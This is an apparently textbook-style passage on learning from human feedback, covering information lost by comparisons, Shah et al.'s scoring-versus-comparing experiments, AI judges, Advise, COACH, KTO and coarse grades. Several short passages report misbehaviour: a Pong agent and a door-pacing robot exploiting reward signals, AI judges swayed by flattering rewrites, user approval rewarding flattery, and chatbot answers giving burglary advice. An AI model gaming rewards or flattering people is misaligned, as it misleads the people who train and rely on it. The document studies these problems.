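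When the true gap is zero, the Fisher information in a sign is four times the square of the height of the error curve at its centre. For a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the height is 0.40 and the information is 0.64. For a Laplace curve with the same standard deviation, the height is 0.71 and the information is 2. With either curve, the average of N full scores has a variance of 1/N, so each score contributes 1. When errors follow the Laplace curve, 100 signs therefore estimate the gap as precisely as the average of 200 scores.

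This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because a full score with Laplace errors also carries information of 2. The average uses only half of that information. The median of the scores, which extreme values barely affect, would do as well as the signs.

Signs quickly lose their advantage as the gap grows. With Laplace errors, signs beat the average only while the true gap is below about 0.29, where two-thirds of the signs agree. At a gap of 1, each sign is worth only 28% of a score in an average. Under heavy-tailed noise, the case for using signs is therefore strongest for close comparisons. For other comparisons, a developer who has the scores would do better to combine them using a method that resists extreme values.

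### Finding the best option from comparisons alone

A learner that only needs to find the best option may never need to know how much better one option is than another. Suppose someone is adjusting a hearing aid with one dial, numbered from 0 to 9, and the sound gets steadily worse on either side of a single best setting. The wearer tries 3 and 6 and prefers 6, so the best setting must be above 3. The wearer then tries 5 and 7 and prefers 5, so the best setting must be below 7. Each answer removes a third of the remaining range.

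Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, extended this kind of search to many dials and to comparisons that are sometimes wrong. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one dial at random and hold the others still.
2. Narrow down the best setting for that dial by comparing pairs of settings.
3. Repeat each comparison until the majority is clear enough to trust.
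4. Move to the new setting, pick another dial at random, and start again.

At the third step, comparing two settings that are almost equally good could take endless repeats. The algorithm avoids this by trying several spaced settings. The theory assumes that the function being minimized, such as discomfort, is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl and has no flat stretches. Three evenly spaced settings on such a curve can't all be equally good, so at least one comparison between them has a clear answer.

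If the comparisons come from noisy judgments that follow Thurstone's model, the distance from the best possible result after T comparisons with n dials is at most proportional to n√(n/T), ignoring slowly growing factors. Jamieson and colleagues proved that a method that sees noisy numerical values of the function instead of comparisons can't guarantee better than a constant times √(n/T). Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of queries halves the error with either kind of feedback. The table above helps explain why numbers have so little advantage. As the search nears the best setting, it compares settings that are almost equal, where a sign keeps most of the information.

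The guarantee is much weaker when there are many adjustable numbers. The limit for comparisons is n times the limit for values, and Jamieson and colleagues left open how much of that difference is real. The guarantee would be useless if someone applied it directly to a language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers. Noisy measurements of the slope would help far more than noisy values, since the error could then shrink in proportion to 1/T.

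Often the task is only to pick the best response from a pool. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a policy can gain from M comparisons between responses whose true values are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If every response is a candidate for the question at hand, the average gain over a random choice is at most

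σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2M))

The limit is 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the limit, because it depends only on how good the best of the compared responses is likely to be. Exact scores for the same responses could not exceed it either. Comparing every pair in a group once and choosing the response with the most wins comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when there are many comparisons. In experiments that used a large reward model in place of human annotators, gains grew with the amount of data at close to the predicted rate, whether or not the labels contained errors.

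Comparisons can also be used to find the best combination of parts. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) considers problems such as finding the quickest route through a road network when each road's travel time is unknown and the only information available is which of two complete routes is quicker. The number of possible combinations can double with every extra part, but the paper proves that roughly n² comparisons are enough for any problem of this form with n parts. This is possible because one comparison can settle many others. If swapping one road for another makes one route quicker, the same swap makes every other route quicker where it can be made.

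For some problems, choosing which comparisons to make can still take an impractical amount of computing time. For others, including shortest paths, Cohen-Addad and colleagues give fast algorithms. Comparisons can also identify the best solution without revealing the underlying numbers. In a network whose connections have different weights, even a complete set of comparisons may not reveal the ratios between the weights, because adding a connection with a tiny weight changes the network without changing any comparison.

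### Trading one case against another

These results assume that someone can compare any two complete options by the total the learner is trying to improve. For a chatbot, a complete option is a policy, and its results are spread over millions of conversations, too many for any overseer to read. Overseers instead compare two answers to the same question, and the learner has to weigh a gain on one question against a loss on another.

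Suppose a developer is considering a change that makes all answers shorter. Comparisons favour the shorter answer 84% of the time on questions about drugs, but favour the longer one 69% of the time on requests for essays. If the errors in these judgments have a standard deviation of 1 point in both cases, the change gains 1 point on drug questions and loses 0.5 on essays, so the developer should make it if both kinds of question are equally common. But if essay judgments are noisier, with a standard deviation of 3, the same 69% implies a loss of 1.5 points, and the developer should reject the change. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so they can't settle the decision. Full scores could, but only if a point meant the same thing for drug questions as for essays.

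In principle, an overseer could compare packages of answers, such as a better drug answer and a worse essay against a worse drug answer and a better essay. A few such comparisons would help to determine how much weight each kind of question should get relative to the other. But the number of trade-offs grows quickly with the number of kinds of question, and two packages are harder to compare than two answers.

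Cohen-Addad and colleagues also assume that every comparison is correct. Jamieson and colleagues allow mistakes, but only if each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong and repeated answers are independent. Systematic error can make a comparison more likely to be wrong than right. The search also depends on choosing each new pair based on earlier answers, whereas developers often train reward models on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand.

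## Rankings instead of scores

If people compare more accurately than they score, it may be better to collect comparisons, even though accurate scores would carry more information. Early work on training from human feedback adopted comparisons for roughly this reason.

### Comparisons in early preference training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the score. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour during training, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. A person could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs that people declined to compare.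 These answers don't indicate how good either clip was on its own.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. Call the totals for two clips R₁ and R₂. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula with one change, which was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

With totals of 2 and 1, allowing for random answers lowers the chance of a preference for the better clip from 73% to 71%. The allowance matters more when one clip is obviously better. With totals of 10 and 0, the ordinary formula gives a preference for the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so one accidental answer would give the reward model a penalty of 10 and could distort its values. The allowance raises that chance to 5% and reduces the penalty to 3.

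On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Results were better when they kept collecting comparisons as the system improved. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

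Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. In their experiment on this choice, they replaced the person with a program that knew the true score, then trained one reward model on comparisons and another on the exact total for each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore help the learner even when the scores contain no human error, but the experiment didn't test whether people compare more consistently than they score.

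### People scoring and comparing the same items

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, had already tested people directly. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. One hundred people did each task, each randomly assigned to score or compare. In one task, scorers estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, while comparers saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person. The researchers worked out the order implied by each scorer's numbers and counted how often it was wrong, with a tie counting as half an error.

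| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors in order derived from scores | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
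| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so their figures show how often people disagreed with one another.

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task. The difference was largest for city distances, where the scorers' numbers put two distances in the right order barely more often than a coin toss would. Each group had only about 50 people, so the differences of six points or less in four of the tasks could be due to chance. Comparing was also faster, partly because each answer covered two items, so comparers gave about half as many answers. That could explain the time saved on ages and piano notes, but not all of the time saved on distances and spelling, where comparing took little more than a quarter as long.

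Miscalibration can't explain the scorers' extra errors, because it doesn't change the order of a person's scores, and the researchers only compared scores from the same person. The errors must come from something that varies from answer to answer, such as random guessing or carelessness.

The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out these results, because the comparers did not calculate their answers from scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one. For example, someone can see that one circle fills more of its box than another without knowing what percentage either fills.

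### When fewer errors are enough

A more accurate comparison may still be less useful than a score, because it doesn't measure how far apart two items are. Shah and colleagues worked out how small the errors in comparisons must be to make up for this. Suppose d items have true values that average zero and lie between −B and B. A score is an item's true value plus an error with standard deviation s. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, in which the judged difference between two items has an error with standard deviation c. Both errors are normally distributed. A developer can collect either n scores, spread evenly over the items, or n comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs.

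Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the average squared error in the estimated values, using the best possible method and the least favourable true values. For scores, it is exactly

s² × d/n

For comparisons, it lies between two limits, provided n is large enough:

0.0008 × κ × c² × d/n and (5/κ²) × c² × d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/c) × (1 − Φ(2B/c)), where Φ again gives the area under the bell curve. κ is the chance that a comparison between the best and worst possible items comes out right, multiplied by the chance that it comes out wrong. It is near its maximum of 1/4 when the items are so close that comparisons are almost coin tosses.

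Both errors depend on d/n in the same way, so the choice between the methods depends only on the size of the errors and the spread of the values, not on the number of items or answers. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers, estimating s and c from them, and using comparisons if c is low enough.

The theorem is too loose to determine what counts as "low enough" in most cases. Since κ is at most 1/4, s must be at least nine times c for the theorem to guarantee that comparisons are better, and c must be at least seventy times s for it to guarantee that scores are better. If the best and worst items can differ by as much as 2c, s must be about a hundred times c before comparisons are certain to be better.

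The rule can be made more precise for a large set of items that are all close in value. Each comparison then keeps 64% of the information in a full judgment of the gap and helps estimate two items at once. The average squared error is about 0.79 × c² × d/n, so comparisons are more accurate than scores if c is less than about 1.13 times s. If people compared items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting, c would be about 1.41 times s, and scores would be more accurate. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people having a more direct way to compare. As the items spread out, c has to be even smaller for comparisons to be more accurate.

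To see which method did better in practice on three tasks, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random and estimated the true values from each group's answers.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Order, comparisons | Order, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
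| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

The last two columns measure how well the estimated order matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. They also gave more accurate values for distances and piano notes, but the two methods were about equally accurate for spelling mistakes. Before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled each set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values. This supplied the overall scale, which comparisons alone can't provide. The method for scores also assumed that errors follow a bell curve, so a method less sensitive to wild guesses might have done better.

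The choice of pairs also affects the error. Shah and colleagues (2015) found that the total squared error over all items grows with the square of the number of items if people compare every item with one common reference item, or compare all pairs equally often. If people compare items only in a chain (A with B, B with C, and so on), the error grows at least as fast as the cube, because the estimated difference between the two ends adds up the errors from every link.

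### Whether ratings and rankings agree

The argument so far has assumed that scores and comparisons measure the same quality. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two methods give the same results, using 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from scores, from six of the seven Mechanical Turk tasks. They pooled the two sets and randomly divided them again many times. Only about 0.3% of these divisions produced a difference as large as the one between the original sets.

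This is good evidence that the two kinds of comparison follow different patterns, but they may differ only because one contains more random error. With city distances, the right answer wins 83% of direct comparisons and 54% of derived ones, so the patterns differ even though everyone was trying to judge the same distances.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) studied chatbot answers, where people may disagree about what makes an answer good. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Each item's result combined three people's judgments. The ratings and the rankings gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs.

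In most of these differences, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45% of pairs. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, and the ratings in those pairs tended to be closer together than when both methods picked the same winner.

Disagreement between people could also account for much of the result, since different people gave the ratings and the rankings. Bansal and colleagues measured ordinary disagreement by comparing one person's rankings with the combined rankings of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and the agreement between ratings and rankings, scored the same way, is about 63%. Combined judgments should agree more than a single person's do, so the choice between rating and ranking probably has some effect, but the 59% figure greatly overstates it.

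In a parallel test, the language model GPT-3.5 produced both ratings and rankings, so differences between judges can't explain why the two disagreed. They differed for 58% of pairs, although they gave opposite winners in only 9%. In another test, ratings of two answers shown side by side differed from ratings of answers shown one at a time in 58% of cases, even though both used the same seven-point scale. Seeing the alternative may therefore change a judgment as much as switching from scores to rankings does.

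Rankings also appeared to be much better training data than ratings when people evaluated the results by comparing answers, but not when they rated them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. People then judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the chatbot's win rate rose from 33.9% without selection to 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the rankings model. When people rated answers, the gains were about 5 points with the ratings model and 4 with the rankings model.

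### Recent evidence from people and from AI judges

Recent papers on how people judge mostly cite older experiments. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several studies in which people agreed more when they judged which of two documents better matched a search than when they graded documents separately. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that length and tone sway both people and AI models more when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time.

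Most of the new experiments use AI models as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four models pairs of chatbot answers and noted which answer each model preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers, but only 9% when they scored them separately.

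A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also rarely change its scores, so stability alone doesn't prove that the scores were good. Tripathi and colleagues therefore tested answers to formatting instructions, where a program could check whether each answer complied. When both answers followed all the instructions, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, the models declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although they were allowed to. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, while separate scores still identified the better answer about as often as before.

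*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem with two small OpenAI models. On a ten-point scale, the average scores the models gave to two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, which could be due to chance. When the models had to choose between two answers, they still picked a winner, but they often picked a different one when they judged the same pair again.

By contrast, *MENLO* (2025) found that showing AI judges two answers together, instead of having them score each separately, improved their accuracy at picking the preferred one by up to 18.0%. Giving the judges graded examples closed little of that gap. The test covered answers in 47 languages, with detailed grading instructions.

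These results may be compatible, because comparing answers involves both seeing the alternative and choosing a winner. Seeing another answer gives the judge a reference point, which could explain the improvement in *MENLO*. Having to choose between answers of equal quality forces the judge to rely on something other than quality, such as tone. These experiments with AI judges don't show how people would behave under the same conditions.

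### Scores can help even when nobody knows the scales

Wang and Shah proved that scores can still help when raters are miscalibrated, although miscalibration is a common argument for using only rankings. Suppose the first ibuprofen answer is truly worth 7 and the second 5. A severe physician reports the true values, while a lenient one adds 3 to everything. A coin toss decides which physician scores which answer, and each scores only one. The learner sees both scores but knows nothing about the physicians' scales.

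| | First answer | Second answer | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe physician scores the first answer | 7 | 8 | Second (wrong) | 1 |
| Lenient physician scores the first answer | 10 | 5 | First (right) | 5 |

A learner that always picks the higher score is right half the time, the same as guessing. Wang and Shah's method picks the higher score with a probability that increases with the gap, for example

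½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

With a gap of 5, it correctly picks the higher score 92% of the time. With a gap of 1, it wrongly picks the higher score 75% of the time, so it is right 25% of the time. The two assignments are equally likely, so it is right 58% of the time overall.

This works for any scales that preserve each physician's order. Subtracting the second answer's score from the first's in each row gives −1 and +5, which add up to 4. This total also equals the severe physician's own gap between the answers (7 − 5) plus the lenient physician's (10 − 8). If the first answer is better, both physicians' gaps must be positive, so the total is positive too. So whenever one assignment gives the worse answer a higher score, the other must favor the better answer by a larger gap, and the learner picks the higher-scored answer more often when that answer is the better one.

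The method has to involve chance, because Wang and Shah proved that no deterministic rule is better than guessing for every possible pair of scales. They also proved that, even with many reviewers, picking the answer with the higher average or median score isn't guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The same idea can improve a ranking that comparisons leave incomplete. Suppose one physician scores answers A and B, another scores A and C, and both prefer A. The comparisons don't show whether B is better than C, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. A method that also uses the scores for B and C has a slightly better chance of ordering them correctly. Wang and Shah proved that when pairs and reviewers are matched at random and every true order is equally likely, a method of this kind finds the correct complete ranking more often than any method that uses only the comparisons.

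The advantage over guessing can be small. In a simulation with one accurate reviewer and one who always scored higher, the method was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When both reviewers were accurate, it was wrong nearly 40% of the time, although picking the higher score would never have been wrong. A developer who has good reason to trust the scales should therefore use the scores more directly.

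Wang and Shah's result doesn't contradict the Mechanical Turk experiments, because it requires each person's scores to agree with that person's rankings, apart from random error. They consider this assumption reasonable for careful work such as reviewing scientific papers, but not for quick paid tasks.

Developers can also collect both scores and comparisons. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues added comparisons to answers that people had already rated, then trained a reward model with a method that combined the two approaches. The model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 other reward models at the start of October 2024.

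## Approval, disapproval and coarse grades

A comparison doesn't show whether either option is good enough. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two values, so two excellent answers and two dangerous ones can produce identical data. A yes-or-no verdict on a single answer adds a zero point, the line between acceptable and unacceptable, but it doesn't rank answers on the same side of that line. If a physician approves both ibuprofen answers, the verdicts don't show which one the physician thinks is better.

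Many comparisons may need to record whether each answer is good or bad, as well as which is better. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory relabel each of 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people picked the better of two chatbot answers. The labellers could also choose "both are good" or "both are bad", and the majority chose "both are bad" for 25% of pairs. In one pair, a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asked whether to go late at night, and both answers gave practical advice.

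The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick a winner even when both answers were bad. Yeh and colleagues argue that these choices were arbitrary or based on minor details. They inferred this from the answers and did not ask the annotators, some of whom may have correctly picked the less harmful answer. But even a correct choice misleads a learner that treats every winner as an example of good behaviour. The 25% figure is also rough, because sampling error alone makes anything from 18% to 32% plausible and the three relabellers agreed only moderately (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

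### Approval as evidence that an action was right

Some systems learn while a person watches and says "right" or "wrong" after an action. The Advise algorithm, from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), treats each label as evidence about whether the action was the best one available. The obvious alternative is to convert the labels into rewards, such as +1 and −1.

Let C be the rater's consistency, the chance that a label is correct. If an action is right, the chance of a particular sequence of r approvals and w disapprovals is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If the action is wrong, C and 1 − C change places. When both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

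P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is approvals minus disapprovals. With C = 0.8, one approval gives 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. Five approvals and two disapprovals also give 98%, because only the difference counts. With C = 0.55, three approvals give just 65%, and with C = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

Advise then assumes that each situation has only one right action, so approving one action lowers the probability that the others are right. With C = 0.8, each net approval multiplies an action's odds by four. If a robot can move in four directions with net approvals of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the odds are 64 : 4 : 1 : 1, and the first direction has a 91% probability of being right.

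The system also learns from the task's own rewards, such as points in a game, and Advise multiplies the probabilities from this experience by those from the human's feedback. Suppose experience gives two actions probabilities of 30% and 70%, while one approval of the first action gives them 80% and 20%. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the system chooses the approved action 63% of the time. As approvals accumulate, they outweigh experience unless the system has also become more certain from experience.

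Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the human trainer. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for converting labels into rewards. When labels followed half the actions and 80% were correct, Advise still did better on Frogger (0.22 versus 0.05) but slightly worse on Pac-Man (0.13 versus 0.17).

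The simulated trainer made only random errors, as the formula assumes. If a real trainer consistently mistakes a wrong action for the right one, ten approvals produce odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) cites a later study that validated the method with human trainers, but they can still have consistent misconceptions.

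Adding up approvals as reward creates a different problem. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away. Each step back and forward again earns a net 0.5, so the robot can collect more reward by pacing in front of the door than by going through it. Griffith and colleagues found such loops when they converted labels into rewards. In Frogger they had to keep the reward for an approval very small, and in Pac-Man the character moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost approached. Advise avoids this problem because it uses approvals only to estimate which action is right and doesn't add them up as reward.

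### Approval as "better than what you were doing"

Advise assumes that the same action deserves the same label throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people don't always judge this way. They asked paid online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. Workers learned that their dog was already "good", "alright" or "bad" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green squares. Workers responded to each step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

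| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the same first step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen worse and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the action's advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of the system's current behaviour

Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. The middle action has an advantage of about +3 when the system nearly always takes the worst action, and about −3 when it nearly always takes the best. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the system comes to take it routinely, which could explain why trainers give less feedback over time, although they may also just get tired.

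The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes an approved action more likely and a disapproved one less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the algorithm reaches a policy that no small change can improve.

The dog experiment only partly supports this model. A dog that repeats its usual "alright" behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it. Under the model, the "good" dog should have received the harshest response because its behaviour had become worse, but it didn't. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance. People may judge both whether the step was an improvement and whether it was right.

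If approval partly means "better than before", its zero point rises as the system improves. The same person may later reject behaviour they once approved, so a developer who pools approvals from successive versions mixes different standards. In Advise, five early approvals and five later disapprovals of a middling action cancel out.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with an older method, TAMER, on a wheeled robot. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. They first taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid approvals that added up to a strong signal. Later, a single approval for staying still made the robot move, because it was weaker than the earlier total and lowered the predicted feedback for staying below that for moving. In COACH, any approval makes the action more likely. COACH learned all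 five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

COACH has trouble correcting a habit. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) points out that updates like COACH's become small when the system is nearly certain what to do. Under a common way of calculating probabilities, a disapproval changes the system's preference for an action one-fiftieth as much when the action's probability is 99% as when it is 50%. For the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that adjusts preferences directly.

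### What silence means

Overseers leave many actions unlabelled, so a learning algorithm needs a rule for handling them. Advise ignores them, and COACH leaves the policy unchanged. Silence can still be informative if the overseer has consistent habits. Suppose an overseer speaks up mostly to object, and says nothing after 60% of right actions but only 10% of wrong ones. Silence would then raise a 50% chance that an action was right to 86%. If another overseer speaks up mostly to praise, and says nothing after 20% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, silence would lower the same 50% chance to 22%.

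A learner can estimate these habits instead of assuming them. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, SABL, that learns how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, and *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) cites work on how to interpret silence in policy shaping. The estimates are useful only if the trainer's silence depends on whether the action is right or wrong, which it doesn't when the trainer has looked away.

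### Training language models on single verdicts

People can approve or disapprove of a chatbot's answer without seeing an alternative, for example by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for training a language model directly on such verdicts. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

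Like DPO, KTO measures how much training has raised an answer's probability:

r = log(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

It compares r with a reference point, z₀, which is the average of r over the answers the model now gives and so measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the penalties are

approved answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

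disapproved answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

Here β controls how quickly the penalty levels off, and the two λs set the weight of approvals and disapprovals. Both λs are 1 by default, so KTO weights losses and gains equally, unlike prospect theory, which gives losses more weight. If β is 0.1, r is 20 and z₀ is 5, the penalty is 0.18 for an approved answer and 0.82 for a disapproved one. Training lowers the average penalty by raising approved answers above the reference point and pushing disapproved ones below it. If a crude change makes approved answers more likely by moving the whole model further from its starting point, z₀ also rises, which cancels much of the gain.

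Calculating z₀ exactly would take too long, so KTO estimates it by pairing each question with an answer to a different question, averaging r over these mismatched pairs and replacing a negative average with zero. The penalty also flattens at both ends, so an approved answer whose r is 50 below z₀ has less than a thirtieth of the influence it would have at z₀. This protects the model from mislabelled answers, but it can also keep the model from learning difficult correct answers.

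Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with KTO and with DPO. The model scored 39.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before this training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. On tests of general knowledge and programming, the two methods' scores were within a point of each other. In another experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers and gave the rest more weight, and KTO still did at least as well as DPO.

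These results show that a model can learn without seeing answers in pairs, but the experiments didn't test real approvals. The researchers made their labels by splitting comparisons and counting every winner as approved and every loser as disapproved, an assumption they call naive. In the robbery example, one of the two harmful answers would count as approved. The data therefore lacked the zero point that distinguishes verdicts from rankings. Real users also choose when to click and may reward flattery, a problem associated with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

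Later comparisons have not found a consistent winner. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), models with 3 billion parameters scored 15.3% with KTO and 14.4% with DPO, a difference smaller than DPO's variation between runs. Imitating good answers did better, at 18.4%. With 7 billion parameters the order reversed, with DPO at 83.9%, KTO at 80.2% and imitation at 76.4%. KTO produced a stronger and more stable model than DPO for the search system described in *Bathys* (2026), although the developers had prepared the data differently for each method. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) reports unstable training with KTO and suggests that the reference point was responsible.

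A simpler method, Binary Classifier Optimization, trains the model to predict the verdict itself. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that its penalty sets an upper limit on DPO's. Let a be the value the model gives an approved answer and b the value it gives a disapproved one, both measured as in DPO. Then

−log σ(a) − log σ(−b) ≥ −log σ(a − b)

The left side is the penalty for predicting the two verdicts, and the right side is DPO's penalty for the comparison. A model that predicts verdicts well must also rank approved answers above disapproved ones, but a model can rank answers correctly and still predict verdicts badly. For example, if a is −5 and b is −15, DPO's penalty is almost zero, even though training has made the approved answer less likely. The penalty for predicting that answer's verdict is 5.0.

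### Ties and coarse grades

An overseer can give a grade that is finer than a bare choice but coarser than a full score, by saying that two answers are equal or that one is only slightly better. Developers often discard these grades. Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta then merged the top two levels and discarded the others.

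Liu and colleagues propose interpreting a grade as the share of people who would prefer the first answer, so "better" means 100%, "slightly better" means 75% and a tie means 50%. They suggest putting these percentages in the annotators' instructions. During training, a tie pulls the values of the two answers together, while "slightly better" moves the gap between them towards 1.1, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives 75%. "Better" widens the gap without limit.

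Grades help because they contain less random variation than forced choices. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. If annotators must choose, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0, with a variance of 0.16. If they can also record a tie as 0.5, the labels might be 60% wins and 40% ties, which have the same average but a variance of only 0.06. This advantage requires the extra options to leave the average unchanged, so annotators' grades must match the views of the whole population on average.

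In one experiment, a small Llama reward model identified the better answer in 76.7% of RewardBench pairs after training on forced choices, 80.2% with ties as a third option and 81.0% with five grades. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with three grades and did no better with five. A larger reward model generated all the grades, using a method that guaranteed the correct average. The experiment therefore shows how useful accurate grades would be, but it didn't test whether people can give them.

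Liu and colleagues also replaced some decided pairs with ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. With up to 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy stayed within about two points of training without ties. With only ties, the models did no better than guessing, because giving every answer the same value fits such data perfectly. A tie also doesn't show whether the answers are good or bad, since two good answers and two harmful answers both count as 50%. Separate options for "both are good" and "both are bad" would distinguish these cases. Yeh and colleagues recommend these options for a different reason, so that annotators can give their real opinion instead of being forced to choose.

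Fisher information, used earlier for signs, also measures how much extra grades could add. Suppose each judgment of the gap between two answers has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundaries between grades are placed to keep the most information about close pairs. The table gives the share of a full judgment's information that each grading scale keeps.

| Number of grades | True gap of 0 | True gap of 2 |
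|---|---|---|
| 2 (forced choice) | 64% | 13% |
| 3 (with ties) | 81% | 31% |
| 5 | 92% | 56% |
| 7 | 96% | 69% |

For close pairs, a tie option recovers about half of what a forced choice loses, and each further grade adds less, but finer grades still add a lot when the pairs are clearly different. These figures assume the learner knows the boundaries between grades and that those boundaries stay fixed. If the meaning of "slightly better" changes from day to day, the finer scales will keep less than the table shows.

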